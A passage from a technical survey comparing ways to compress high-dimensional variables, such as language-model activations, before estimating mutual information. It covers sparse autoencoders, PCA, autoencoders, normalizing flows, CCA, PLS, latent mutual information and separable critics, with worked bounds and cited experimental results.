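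The number format used to save activations can introduce errors before any of these steps. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that activations in Gemma 3 can exceed 65,536 and overflow the common 16-bit format float16, so they need to be saved in a format with a wider range.

### The part that sparse autoencoders miss

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its codes have thousands of coordinates, most of them zero, so they don't make KSG estimation easier. But studies of its reconstruction errors show whether a small unexplained part of an activation affects the model's predictions. The usual test replaces the activation with its reconstruction and measures how much the model's next-token loss rises.

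Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders with 64 active directions per token and obtained these results:

| Model | Variance missed (%) | Variance missed outside PC1 (%) | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04 | 33 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 14 | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 26 | 0.089 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.3 | 28 | 0.238 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.7 | 22 | 0.080 |

The autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B left 180 times as large a share of the variance unexplained as the one for Qwen-2.5-7B, but it did less damage. Delisle and Tan then removed PC1 before training and added it back to the reconstruction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this raised the explained variance only from 99.96% to 99.98%, but it reduced the increase in loss by 44%. Some of this improvement may come from restoring PC1 exactly, since the model depends heavily on it, but the error outside PC1 also fell by a third.

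Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 activations. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error vector, with a range of 15% to 72%. This suggests that the autoencoders consistently fail to learn some groups of directions. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, adding either the predictable part or the rest back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. Omitting either part therefore harmed the model's predictions.

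Researchers disagree about whether these errors are unusually damaging. Engels and colleagues describe an earlier study in which these errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same size. In later experiments, the gap disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activations. The errors may therefore be no worse than any other change in directions where activations normally vary.

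A rise in loss can overstate or understate the lost MI. The reconstruction may retain information in a form that the later layers cannot use, which raises the loss even though the information is still present. It may also lose information that does not help predict the next token, which would not raise the loss.

### Evidence that leading components suffice

*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 principal components explained 40–90% of the variance in six language models whose activations have about 5,000 coordinates. These figures are weaker evidence for short codes than they seem, mainly because they measure variance rather than task performance, and a single uninformative direction can supply nearly all the variance. The data also came from prompts for six simple tasks, such as naming antonyms or capital cities, which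 probably vary less than ordinary text.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues point out that activations from the middle layers, where one direction dominates, often give the best results for representing whole texts. Activations can therefore carry rich information even when their variance is concentrated. But the classifiers that lost no accuracy without PC1 suggest that this information lies mostly outside the dominant direction.

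Variance and information agree in some cases. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to answer questions about English sentences. Just before the output, features with many possible values, such as which noun is the subject, had more variance than yes-or-no features, such as whether that noun is plural. A feature with more possible values usually has more entropy, so here PCA would tend to keep the more informative feature. Engels and colleagues excluded the first 200 tokens of each text and found that, in Gemma 2 9B, each part of the error mattered roughly in proportion to its size. This also suggests that variance can be a reasonable guide to information once outliers are removed.

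Many low-variance directions are dispensable. In the network with one easy and one hard feature, Lampinen and colleagues note that all but two dimensions of the last layer must be irrelevant to the output. However, variance alone is not enough to identify which two dimensions to keep.

Lampinen and colleagues describe the most direct test of whether leading components suffice. Earlier work kept only the top principal components of transformers' keys and queries, the vectors that determine where attention goes. The simplified models could remain accurate on test data similar to the training data but fail on harder examples. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that these examples may require complex features with little variance. A PCA code that appears to lose nothing on ordinary inputs may therefore lose information that matters only on difficult ones, and an MI estimate averaged over mostly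 ordinary inputs would hardly change.

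## Autoencoders trained on each variable separately

An autoencoder's code can follow curved structure in the data, whereas PCA can only keep straight directions. The encoder E maps a vector x to a code, and the decoder D reconstructs x from that code. Training adjusts both to minimize the average squared or absolute error between x and D(E(x)). As in PCA, the objective involves only one variable at a time, so Y does not affect what the code for X keeps.

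### From codes to an estimate

Butakov and colleagues train one autoencoder on the samples of X and another on the samples of Y, then use only the encoders. They estimate the entropy of each set of codes and the joint entropy of the paired codes, and combine the three:

Î = ĥ(Z_X) + ĥ(Z_Y) − ĥ(Z_X, Z_Y)

If Y already has few coordinates, it can replace its own code in the formula.

This formula does not work for a class label, because a continuous code and a discrete label have no joint density. For labels they use

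Î = ĥ(Z_X) − Σ p̂(y) · ĥ(Z_X | Y = y)

where p̂(y) is the fraction of samples with label y, and the entropy estimate next to it uses only those samples. Suppose the code is a single number, uniform between 0 and 1 for one class and between 1 and 2 for another, and the classes are equally common. The entropy of the code is ln 2 overall and zero within each class, so the MI is ln 2, or 1 bit. In practice, the entropy estimates within classes have less data to work with. With ten equally common classes, 5,000 samples leave only 500 for each.

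The scale of the codes can also affect the estimate. With nearest-neighbour entropy estimators, multiplying the whole code by 10 doesn't change the result of the formula for labels, because every entropy rises by the same amount. In the formula for two continuous codes, rescaling one of them changes which pairs are nearest neighbours, so the estimate can change although the true MI does not. Standardising the codes first is a sensible precaution.

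Separately trained autoencoders cannot overfit to accidental matches between X and Y, because neither encoder depends on which x occurred with which y. Gowri and colleagues split their data to avoid this kind of overfitting. Butakov and colleagues trained the autoencoders and estimated the MI on the same samples in their synthetic tests.

### When the discarded part does no harm

Butakov and colleagues derive the earlier result, that discarding independent noise costs nothing, from a more general bound. Suppose two parts determine X: a signal S and a remainder R. The code C may contain some of the remainder, but it must determine S exactly. Then

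I(S;Y) ≤ I(C;Y) ≤ I(S,R;Y) ≤ I(S;Y) + h(R) − h(R | S,Y)

The first two inequalities follow from the data processing inequality, because S is a function of C, and C is a function of S and R. For the third, the chain rule gives I(S,R;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(R;Y | S). The last term is at most the MI between the remainder R and the pair (S, Y), I(R;S,Y) = h(R) − h(R | S,Y).

The MI between X and Y lies between the second and third quantities, so the loss is at most I(R;S,Y). If R is independent of S and Y jointly, this bound is zero and the code loses no information about Y. For example, let X be an image of a rectangle on a randomly textured background, and let Y be a noisy measurement of the rectangle's area. A code that determines the rectangle's position and size keeps all the information about Y, even if it represents the texture badly.

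To apply this result to activations, a researcher would have to know that the code determines the signal and that the remainder is independent of the signal and Y together. The second condition concerns the dependence between high-dimensional variables, which is what the researcher could not measure in the first place.

Low reconstruction error does not establish either condition, because it measures how much the code missed, not whether the missing part was related to Y. Suppose one pixel in a 784-pixel image is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is that pixel's value. A code that ignores the pixel adds only 0.25/784, or about 0.0003, to the mean squared error, but it loses the full bit of information about Y. High reconstruction error is also inconclusive. In the earlier example with 1,000 independent coordinates of equal variance, the code that keeps only the informative coordinate misses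 99.9% of the variance but loses no information about Y.

Reconstruction error can supply one of the two limits needed to bound the loss. As with PCA, the covariance of the errors gives an upper limit on h(R), but a lower limit on h(R | S,Y) has to come from noise of known size in the activations. Butakov and colleagues derive such lower limits for added noise and for multiplicative noise such as Gaussian dropout. The limit for multiplicative noise includes the average of ln |T_i| for each activation T_i, so it is useless for ReLU layers, where many activations are exactly zero.

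The bound is also harder to apply to an autoencoder than to PCA. When the noise is Gaussian and independent with equal variance in every dimension, PCA splits it into a kept part and a discarded part that are independent of each other. A nonlinear encoder can mix the noise, so that the code partly predicts the noise in the discarded part. Butakov and colleagues note that extending the PCA bound to nonlinear encoders would require a nonlinear counterpart of explained variance.

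### Tests on synthetic images

Butakov and colleagues tested their method on pairs of images with known MI. They began with two short Gaussian vectors, in which each coordinate of one correlated with one coordinate of the other. To spread an MI of κ nats evenly over k such pairs, they set each correlation to

ρ = √(1 − e^(−2κ/k))

For an MI of 4 nats over four pairs, ρ is 0.93. Smooth, invertible functions, which preserve MI, then turned each vector into the parameters of a shape and those parameters into an image. Some images showed Gaussian blobs, defined by two parameters, and others showed rectangles, defined by four. The images were 16×16 or 32×32 pixels, and each test used 5,000 pairs of images.

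They applied each entropy estimator both to the shape parameters and to the autoencoders' codes. Estimates from the parameters contain only estimation error, so comparing the two shows the effect of compression, which did little harm. The weighted Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator (WKL) followed the true MI most closely, while the others tended to overestimate or underestimate it. One of the others, which estimates the density by placing a smooth bump at each sample, underestimated MI by more as the true MI increased.

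Without compression, the classical estimators failed even on smaller images. The table shows mean squared errors for images of blobs, with 5,000 samples.

| Image size | Unweighted Kozachenko–Leonenko | WKL | WKL after PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 9.7 | 29 | 1.87 |
| 8×8 | 66 | 75 | 1.71 |
| 16×16 | no result | no result | 0.67 |

Numerical problems prevented the estimators from producing estimates for raw 16×16-pixel images. On the smaller raw images, WKL did worse than the unweighted version because its estimates varied more. Compression helped a lot, but even the best result in the table corresponds to a typical error of about 0.8 nats.

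These tests suit the method, because the images contain no noise and a code with two or four coordinates can describe them completely. A follow-up paper, *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows* (Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2024), attributes the success of autoencoders with WKL to such images being compressible almost without loss. It also tests WKL on uniformly distributed vectors that cannot be compressed, with true MI between 0 and 10 nats. The root-mean-square error was 1.0 with four coordinates per variable, 128 with eight and 522 with 32. WKL therefore needs very short codes, and the image tests do not show how it performs when a code that short loses information.

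### Autoencoders compared with PCA

Butakov and colleagues compared an autoencoder with PCA, using WKL on 5,000 samples, and found a clear advantage for the autoencoder only on the strongly curved manifold. The earlier curve with 1,000 cosine coordinates shows why. With a code width of one, PCA can lose up to 6.9 nats on that curve, whereas an autoencoder could encode the position t along the curve and decode all 1,000 cosines from it. Perfect reconstruction requires a code that identifies t, so minimising the reconstruction error also preserves the MI. Training may still fail to find this solution, because the decoder would have to learn a function that oscillates very rapidly.

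An autoencoder's advantage over PCA therefore depends on curvature in the data. An autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder cannot achieve a lower squared error than PCA. PCA also has an exact solution and a bound on its loss when the activations contain known noise.

### One shared coordinate among thousands

The example from Gowri and colleagues, with one dependent pair among thousands of coordinates, is as hard for separate autoencoders as for PCA. Suppose each variable has 4,096 coordinates with equal variance and the code width is eight. Keeping the shared coordinate reduces the reconstruction error by 1/4,096 of the total variance, as much as keeping any other. If each encoder kept eight coordinates at random, the chance of keeping the shared one would be 1 in 512 for each variable and about 1 in 262,000 for both. With a code width of 2,048, the chance for both would still be only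 1 in 4.

Better training does not solve this problem, because an encoder with the lowest possible reconstruction error will always drop the shared coordinate if it has slightly less variance than the others. A separately trained autoencoder is guaranteed to lose nothing only if its code is at least as wide as the intrinsic dimension of its variable, even when the dependence dimension is 1. Much of that width then encodes private variation, which is unrelated to the other variable and adds extra coordinates to the estimation problem.

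*Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) also objects that compressing each variable independently can miss features with low variance but high covariance. It adds that the problem may be worse when the shared signal is weak and samples are few. A later dissertation, *Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction for Extracting Useful Representations of Large Empirical Multimodal Datasets* (2024), argues that researchers looking for what two variables share should almost always compress them together. Both works use linear models in their experiments, so their results are more direct evidence against PCA than against autoencoders. But the objection concerns the training objective, which PCA and autoencoders share.

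Separate autoencoders are easier to justify when each variable has few dimensions in total, as in the image tests. In other cases, the MI between the codes still equals the MI between the reconstructions if the decoders turn different codes into different reconstructions. The estimate then applies to the reconstructions, and the original activations may share more information.

### Normalizing flows lose nothing but stay wide

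A normalizing flow is a neural network in which every layer is smooth and invertible. Its output has as many coordinates as its input and determines the input exactly. Applying a flow f_X to X and another flow f_Y to Y therefore preserves the MI:

I(f_X(X); f_Y(Y)) = I(X;Y)

The flows lose no information, but they leave two 1,000-coordinate layers with 1,000 coordinates each, far too many for KSG. They have to make estimation easier by giving the data a simpler distribution.

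In their 2024 follow-up, Butakov and colleagues train both flows together to make the joint distribution of the outputs as close to Gaussian as possible. In the simplest version, each output coordinate of one flow correlates with at most one coordinate of the other. The estimate applies the Gaussian formula for mutual information to each pair and sums the results.

For the general Gaussian version, the error, apart from sampling error, is provably at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true joint distribution of the outputs and the fitted Gaussian. This divergence may stay large even after perfect training, because separate flows reshape each variable without changing how the two depend on each other. Suppose one output is a standard Gaussian number and the other is the same number with a random sign. Each output is Gaussian and their correlation is zero, so the formula gives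 an MI of zero. The true MI is infinite, because knowing one output narrows the other to two possible values.

With 10,000 samples, the method performed well on synthetic images and gave reasonable estimates for several non-Gaussian distributions that are hard to compress. Foresti and colleagues agree that such estimators can handle many dimensions and high MI, but argue that the narrow choice of output distributions hinders their use on real data. Butakov and colleagues also warn that the covariance matrix can become nearly singular, causing numerical problems, when data lie on a low-dimensional manifold, as activations may well do. Flows that map a short vector to a longer one without merging points are a possible remedy, but they are lossless only for data on the learned manifold.

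*Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) uses the same invariance to separate the different contributions two inputs make to the information about a target.

Flows can also estimate MI without simplifying each variable first. Butakov, Semenenko and colleagues (2025), in *FMMI*, train a flow that turns shuffled pairs into real pairs. In one version, the flow moves one variable and holds the other fixed. Because dependence concentrates the pairs in a smaller region, the flow shrinks volumes, and the MI is the average logarithm of the shrinking factor. For two Gaussian variables with correlation 0.9, the map

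(x, y) → (x, 0.9x + 0.436y)

turns independent pairs into correlated ones. It shrinks areas to 0.436 of their original size, and −ln 0.436 is 0.83 nats, the value from the Gaussian formula.

On synthetic data with 100,000 training samples, this version consistently outperformed two recent diffusion-based estimators and needed a twentieth as many training steps. It still requires a lot of computation and many samples. The main term in its proven error bound shrinks only as N^(−1/(d+5)), where d is the dimension in which the flow operates. At d = 20, halving that term requires about 34 million times as many samples, although typical errors may fall much faster than this worst-case bound.

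## Encoders trained on both variables

Separately trained encoders can use most of their code dimensions for variation in one variable that is unrelated to the other, because their training ignores which x occurred with which y. The alternative is to train the encoders on the pairs, with an objective that favors keeping what the two variables share. These encoders can find one shared coordinate among thousands, but the final estimate then needs pairs that were not used in training.

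### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is the linear version of this idea. It finds a weight vector for each variable, a and b, that makes the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = maximum over a and b of correlation(aᵀX, bᵀY)

It then finds the most correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. A single calculation gives all the pairs. If Σ_X and Σ_Y are the covariance matrices and Σ_XY contains the covariances between coordinates of X and coordinates of Y, the canonical correlations are the singular values of

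Σ_X^(−1/2) · Σ_XY · Σ_Y^(−1/2)

The outer factors whiten each variable, which gives every direction a variance of 1, so variance doesn't affect what CCA keeps. In the earlier example where PCA keeps 99% of the variance but none of the MI, CCA keeps the low-variance coordinate and loses no MI.

For jointly Gaussian variables, the canonical correlations determine the MI exactly. Whitening and rotating the variables are invertible steps, so they leave the MI unchanged. Afterwards, each coordinate of X correlates with at most one coordinate of Y, and uncorrelated Gaussian variables are independent. The MI is therefore the sum over separate pairs:

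I(X;Y) = −½ Σ ln(1 − ρᵢ²)

A code that keeps every pair with a nonzero correlation loses nothing, and the number of such pairs is the dependence dimension.

Abdelaleem and colleagues derive the same formula from neural estimators. For Gaussian data, the ideal critic is a quadratic function of the canonical coordinates u and v:

T = Σ [ρᵢ/(1 − ρᵢ²)] · [uᵢvᵢ − (ρᵢ/2)(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)]

An estimator restricted to quadratic critics therefore gives the CCA formula. The formula was tested on two 500-coordinate vectors, made by copying each coordinate of two ten-coordinate Gaussian vectors 50 times. With effectively unlimited data, it recovered the true MI once it included at least ten canonical pairs.

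### How the formula goes wrong

With limited data, the sample correlations are too high, because CCA chooses the weights that fit the sample best. Suppose X and Y are independent Gaussian vectors with p and q coordinates. The squared sample correlations then add up to pq/(N − 1) on average. Since −ln(1 − x) is never less than x, the formula returns on average at least

pq / (2(N − 1)) nats

although the true MI is zero. With 1,000 samples, this minimum is 0.03 nats for two vectors of eight coordinates and 5 nats for two vectors of 100. If p + q is at least N, some sample correlation is exactly 1 and the estimate is infinite. Two independent layers of 1,000 coordinates would therefore appear to share infinite information in any sample of up to 2,000 inputs.

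Fitting the weights and measuring the correlations between short codes on the same pairs inflates the correlations. Fitting the weights on half of the pairs and measuring the correlations on the other half removes most of this inflation. But if the first half is too small, the weights may miss the shared signal.

If the relation is nonlinear, the formula can err in either direction, and more data does not help. For example, if X and Y are Gaussian variables with correlation 0.9, replacing Y with its cube leaves the MI at 0.83 nats, because cubing is one-to-one. But the correlation drops to 0.70, so the formula gives only 0.33 nats.

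The formula can also overestimate mutual information when two variables share only a class. For example, if X and Y both record the same coin flip as +1 or −1, each with its own Gaussian noise of variance 0.01, their mutual information is at most the coin's entropy, 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.96 nats because their correlation is 0.99.

CCA can also count the same dependence several times. Let u and v be standard Gaussian numbers with correlation 0.9, let X consist of u, (u² − 1)/√2 and (u³ − 3u)/√6, and let Y consist of the same functions of v. The canonical correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, and the formula adds

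0.83 + 0.53 + 0.38 = 1.74 nats

The true MI is still 0.83 nats, because u determines all of X and v determines all of Y. Something similar probably happened when Abdelaleem and colleagues passed ten pairs of hidden variables through random nonlinear networks with 500 outputs. The CCA estimate kept rising as they included more canonical pairs, with no sign of an upper limit.

These last errors come from the Gaussian formula, not from the codes. A researcher can instead use CCA as an encoder and apply KSG to its codes. The true MI of those codes cannot exceed that of the original variables, but linear codes can still miss a nonlinear dependence.

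### Joint against separate compression

CCA has to invert both covariance matrices, which is impossible with fewer samples than coordinates. Partial least squares (PLS) avoids the inversion by maximising covariance instead of correlation, but this gives high-variance directions an advantage again. Regularised CCA is a compromise. It replaces each covariance matrix Σ with

(1 − c)·Σ + c·(identity matrix)

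where c = 0 gives CCA and c = 1 gives PLS.

*Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction* compares these methods with separate PCA on synthetic data. Each variable had 1,000 coordinates, which mixed noise, one shared signal and either 1 or 30 private signals. The encoders were fitted to 300 or 3,000 pairs and tested on new ones. The score was the correlation between the two variables' codes for these new pairs, minus the correlation expected from random codes of the same width.

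| Private signals per variable | Code width | PCA | PLS | Regularised CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Misses the shared signal if the private one is stronger | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| 1 | 2 | Works at all signal strengths | Highly accurate | Highly accurate |
| 30 | 1 | Fails even if the signals are about equally strong | Weaker, improves with samples | Nearly perfect |
| 30 | 30 | Partial recovery, fails for the weakest shared signals | Partial recovery | Works at all strengths, less accurately |
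| 30 | 31 | Works at all strengths, far from perfectly | Partial recovery | Works at all strengths, less accurately |

Ordinary CCA found nothing with 300 pairs, but with 3,000 it did about as well as regularised CCA.

Extra samples helped PCA little when the private signals were stronger. PCA needed a code wide enough for all 30 private signals and the shared one, while regularised CCA needed only one coordinate. This difference is decisive for MI estimation because KSG can handle one coordinate per variable but not 31.

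The wide codes also picked up chance correlations. With 300 samples, the 900 correlations between two independent 30-coordinate codes are each typically about 1/√300 in size. The square root of the sum of their squares is √3, or about 1.7, while a perfectly recovered shared signal would score only 1 on the same measure.

In a further experiment with ten shared signals, regularised CCA did best at a code width of about ten. PCA did best at a width of about the total number of shared and private signals. The difference between the two best widths therefore gives a rough count of the private signals.

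Pairs of MNIST digits that shared only their class gave similar results. Regularised CCA found the shared signal with shorter codes than PCA, both with 1,000 training pairs and with more. The paper recommends always avoiding PCA when the goal is to find what two variables have in common. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a linear Gaussian model and one image dataset.

Separate PCA can also fail because of sampling noise alone. Swain, Ridout and Nemenman (2025), in *Better Together*, calculated how strong a shared signal has to be before each linear method can detect it. In their model, every coordinate has noise of variance 1, and one shared signal adds variance a² along a direction in X and b² along a direction in Y. With q_X and q_Y for the number of coordinates per sample, separate PCA recovers part of both directions only if

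a² ≥ q_X + √q_X and b² ≥ q_Y + √q_Y

Below its threshold, the leading component has no systematic relation to the true direction. PCA on the concatenated vector (X, Y) has a single condition:

a² + b² ≥ (q_X + q_Y) + √(q_X + q_Y)

The condition for PLS, which uses only the covariances between X and Y, depends on the product ab, so a strong signal in X can now make up for a weak one in Y.

With 100 samples, 100 coordinates in X, 2,000 in Y, and b² = 6.25, separate PCA cannot find the signal in Y however strong the signal in X is, because b² would have to be at least 24.5. Joint PCA succeeds once a² reaches 19.3, and PLS once a² reaches about 6.7. PLS does better here, although it uses less of the data, because it ignores the many chance correlations among the 2,000 coordinates of Y.

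These exact thresholds apply to a simplified model, but PLS also detected the signal before joint PCA in simulations of a more realistic model. Swain and colleagues applied the three methods to 304 pairs of consecutive syllables in a finch's song, with more than 5,000 coordinates per syllable. This test on real data was less decisive because all three methods found a similar leading signal.

### Latent mutual information

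Latent mutual information (LMI), the method of Gowri and colleagues, extends joint compression to nonlinear encoders. It uses two encoders, E_X and E_Y, and four decoders. Two of the decoders reconstruct each variable from its own code, as in ordinary autoencoders. The other two, the cross-decoders, predict each variable from the other one's code. Let D_XY be the decoder that predicts Y from the code of X, and let d_X and d_Y be the ambient dimensions. Training minimises the sum of four average squared errors:

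L = (1/d_X) · average of ‖X − D_XX(E_X(X))‖²
 + (1/d_Y) · average of ‖Y − D_YY(E_Y(Y))‖²
 + (1/d_X) · average of ‖X − D_YX(E_Y(Y))‖²
 + (1/d_Y) · average of ‖Y − D_XY(E_X(X))‖²

Training stops when the validation error has not improved for 30 epochs. The remaining steps follow the split-half procedure described earlier, with eight-coordinate codes by default and KSG with k = 3.

Each network has three hidden layers whose sizes depend only on the ambient dimension, so the user has nothing to tune. The cross-decoders use 50% dropout during training.

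The cross-decoders' error for each coordinate also shows which parts of one variable can be predicted from the other. For paired images of zeros and ones, the errors were low for the pixels that distinguish the digits. Errors are also low for pixels that never vary, although these contain no information.

### Why cross-prediction should preserve information

If only Y is compressed, the information loss is h(X | Z_Y) − h(X | Y). The second term does not depend on the encoder, so a good encoder has to make h(X | Z_Y) small. This entropy is hard to compute, but the error in predicting X from the code limits it. Let X have d coordinates and let eᵢ be the average squared error for coordinate i. The limit follows in three steps:

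- The entropy of a vector is at most the sum of the entropies of its coordinates, so h(X | Z_Y) ≤ Σ h(Xᵢ | Z_Y).
- A Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance, and no predictor can have a squared error below the remaining variance. Each term is therefore at most ½ ln(2πe·eᵢ).
- The logarithm is concave, so replacing every eᵢ with their average, the mean squared error (MSE), can only increase the sum.

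Together these give

h(X | Z_Y) ≤ (d/2) · ln(2πe · MSE)

Gowri and colleagues give this bound as a constant plus ½ ln(MSE), without the factor d, in both the preprint and the published version. Their inequality can still hold if the constant is large enough, but it greatly understates the effect of better prediction. For 1,000 coordinates, halving the MSE lowers the bound by 347 nats, whereas their formula gives a reduction of only 0.35 nats.

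The bound justifies the training objective but does not show how much MI the trained encoder loses. To limit that loss, a researcher would have to subtract h(X | Y), which is as hard to estimate as the MI itself. The bound can also be loose. Let X have 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1, one of which has correlation 0.9 with Y. An ideal encoder and decoder reduce the MSE only from 1 to 0.99919, because the other 999 coordinates are unpredictable. The true loss of MI is zero, but the bound allows a loss of 0.43 nats, about half of the MI. The training error is also a poor measure of how much shared information the encoder keeps, since keeping all of it rather than none lowers the error by less than 0.1%.

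### Results on Gaussian data

Gowri and colleagues tested LMI on Gaussian vectors with 10 to 5,000 coordinates, a dependence dimension of 1 to 9 and a true MI of 0 to 2 bits. Each estimate used 2,000 samples. LMI had the lowest error in 83% of the settings and ranked datasets by MI most accurately in 87%. KSG, MINE and InfoNCE failed almost completely above 100 coordinates, while LMI's estimates were stable up to 5,000. The results were similar after three kinds of nonlinear transformation that preserve MI.

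In the earlier test with one correlated pair, LMI needed at most 4,000 samples to come within 0.1 bit of the true value, even with 50 coordinates. KSG, MINE and InfoNCE had all failed by the time the number of coordinates reached 37.

LMI's accuracy depends much more on the dependence dimension. When every coordinate of X correlated with one of Y, LMI lost its advantage over the other estimators, and all performed so poorly that Gowri and colleagues relaxed the target to 0.4 bits. Part of this difficulty is unavoidable for linear detection. In a Gaussian model, Abdelaleem and colleagues find that the number of samples needed to detect any dependence grows roughly as the square of the dependence dimension divided by the MI. Detecting the same MI spread over twice as many pairs therefore takes about four times as many samples.

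Gowri and colleagues also varied the code width. They used 5,000 samples of vectors with 1,000 coordinates, a dependence dimension of 4 and a true MI of 1 bit.

| Code width per variable | LMI estimate (bits) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.69 |

MINE and InfoNCE gave values close to zero. But even at the best width, the LMI estimate was 28% too low, on data well suited to the method. Gowri and colleagues suggest trying several widths and keeping the largest estimate, because compression cannot raise the true MI. This is a reasonable heuristic, but the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

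They also tried linking the two encoders with a term that rewards high MI between the codes, as measured by MINE or InfoNCE, instead of the cross-decoders. This gave slightly worse results on the Gaussian data. KSG gave better final estimates than InfoNCE. On codes from vectors with 100 coordinates and 1 bit of MI, the KSG estimate quickly approached the true value during training, while the InfoNCE estimate rose slowly and stayed below it.

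### Cross-prediction at most doubles the weight of a shared coordinate

Despite the good results, LMI may miss some of the information two variables share. The limits in this subsection are derived from the loss function for linear encoders and decoders, not from experiments.

Suppose the coordinates of X are independent of one another, and so are those of Y. Let one coordinate of X, with variance v_X, have correlation ρ with one coordinate of Y, with variance v_Y. Keeping it in the code of X reduces the error in reconstructing X by v_X and the error in predicting Y by ρ²v_Y. The loss L therefore falls by

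v_X/d_X + ρ²v_Y/d_Y

A private coordinate of variance 1 reduces L by 1/d_X, because it does not help to predict Y. If X and Y have equally many coordinates and the shared ones both have variance v, the shared coordinate takes priority only if

v(1 + ρ²) > 1

Since ρ² cannot exceed 1, cross-prediction at most doubles the weight of a shared coordinate. The shared coordinate needs at least 55% of the variance of the private ones at ρ = 0.9, and at least 50% even with perfect correlation.

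LMI therefore improves on separate autoencoders when the variances are similar. In the example with one shared coordinate among 4,096 of equal variance, the best linear encoders always keep the shared one. But if eight private coordinates each have more than twice its variance, they fill a code of width eight and the encoders drop the shared coordinate. Private signals can easily be that strong in activations, where variance differs widely between features. The Gaussian tests did not cover this case, because their shared coordinates had several times the variance of the private ones.

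The limit is much less severe when Y has few coordinates, because L divides each variable's error by its number of coordinates. If X has 4,096 coordinates and Y is a single number of variance 1, a correlation of 0.9 gives the shared coordinate an extra weight of 0.81 × 4,096, or about 3,300. LMI should therefore work much better with a low-dimensional label than with a second wide layer.

The two encoders can also keep different shared features. Each encoder learns to predict the other variable, so Abdelaleem and colleagues are inaccurate in describing LMI as compressing X and Y independently. But neither encoder is trained to match the other's code, because E_X and E_Y never appear in the same term of L. Suppose X and Y share two features, A and B, each with correlation 0.9 between the variables. A has variance 2 in X and 1 in Y, while B has variance 1 in X and 2 in Y. With a code width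 of one, the weights are as follows.

| Encoder | Weight of A | Weight of B | Feature kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| E_X | 2 + 0.81 = 2.81 | 1 + 1.62 = 2.62 | A |
| E_Y | 1 + 1.62 = 2.62 | 2 + 0.81 = 2.81 | B |

The original variables have 1.66 nats of mutual information, but their codes are independent. This cannot happen with CCA, because it computes its directions in matched pairs. A code width of two would also prevent it here.

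### Dependence that cross-prediction cannot detect

Squared error rewards a decoder for predicting the mean. If the mean of each variable is the same whatever the value of the other, the cross-decoders learn nothing, even when the variables are strongly dependent. Gowri and colleagues point out this general condition. A simple example, derived here from the loss, is

Y = X·ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise independent of X, and the distribution of X is symmetric around zero. Given X, the mean of Y is X times the mean of ε, which is zero. Given Y, reversing the signs of both X and ε leaves Y unchanged and is equally probable, so the mean of X is also zero. The best prediction in either direction is zero, and LMI reduces to two separate autoencoders.

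The MI is still positive, because Y varies more when |X| is larger. If X is −10, −1, 1 or 10 with equal probability, the MI is about 0.43 nats. Predicting Y² instead of Y would reveal this dependence, because the mean of Y² given X is X², but a researcher would have to suspect the symmetry to try this.

The failure does no harm if separate autoencoders would keep the relevant coordinates anyway. Gowri and colleagues tested this with two symmetric distributions, a noisy circle and an equal mixture of two Gaussians with correlations of 0.9 and −0.9. They used 1,000 samples and a code width of one, and gradually added independent Gaussian coordinates. LMI's estimates fell quickly as these coordinates competed for the code. MINE, InfoNCE and KSG also fell to nearly zero before the vectors reached ten coordinates, so the weakness is not specific to squared error. The versions of LMI that reward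 MI between the codes tolerated more added coordinates, but they too failed with eight.

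## Compression inside neural estimators

LMI trains its encoders to predict coordinates and then applies KSG to the codes. Many neural estimators can compress and estimate in a single training run because their critics contain a pair of encoders. The critic supplies the estimate, so the codes can have many more dimensions than KSG could handle. *Mutual Information Can Be Estimated when Undersampled Data Have Low-Dimensional Latent Structure* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman) describes neural estimators as implicitly projecting data onto low-dimensional spaces, and treats MI estimation as a dimensionality reduction problem.

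### An inner product of two codes

A separable critic scores a pair by the inner product of two codes:

T(x, y) = g(x)·h(y) = g₁(x)h₁(y) + … + g_k(x)h_k(y)

Here g and h are neural networks with k outputs each, so k is the code width. With two 500-coordinate vectors and k = 32, the critic reduces each pair from 1,000 numbers to 64 before scoring it. Training adjusts both networks to raise the InfoNCE estimate. The score depends on x and y only through their codes, so with exact averages

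estimate ≤ I(g(X);h(Y)) ≤ I(X;Y)

The second step follows from the data-processing inequality. Training therefore raises a lower bound on the MI between the codes, and encoding a coordinate private to one variable does not raise this bound, however large the coordinate's variance. In LMI, by contrast, cross-prediction at most doubles the weight of a shared coordinate when both variables have the same number of dimensions.

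A separable critic can also detect dependence that leaves the mean unchanged. In the earlier example Y = X·ε, where LMI's cross-decoders learn nothing, the ideal critic is, up to a constant,

−ln|x| − y²/(2x²) − ln p(y)

This is the inner product of (−ln|x|, 1/x², 1) and (1, −y²/2, −ln p(y)), so a separable critic with a code width of three can represent it exactly.

A single training run makes it harder to distinguish information loss from estimation error. A low estimate may come from a narrow code, a weak network, poor training or too few samples.

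### Noisy codes with a cost for information

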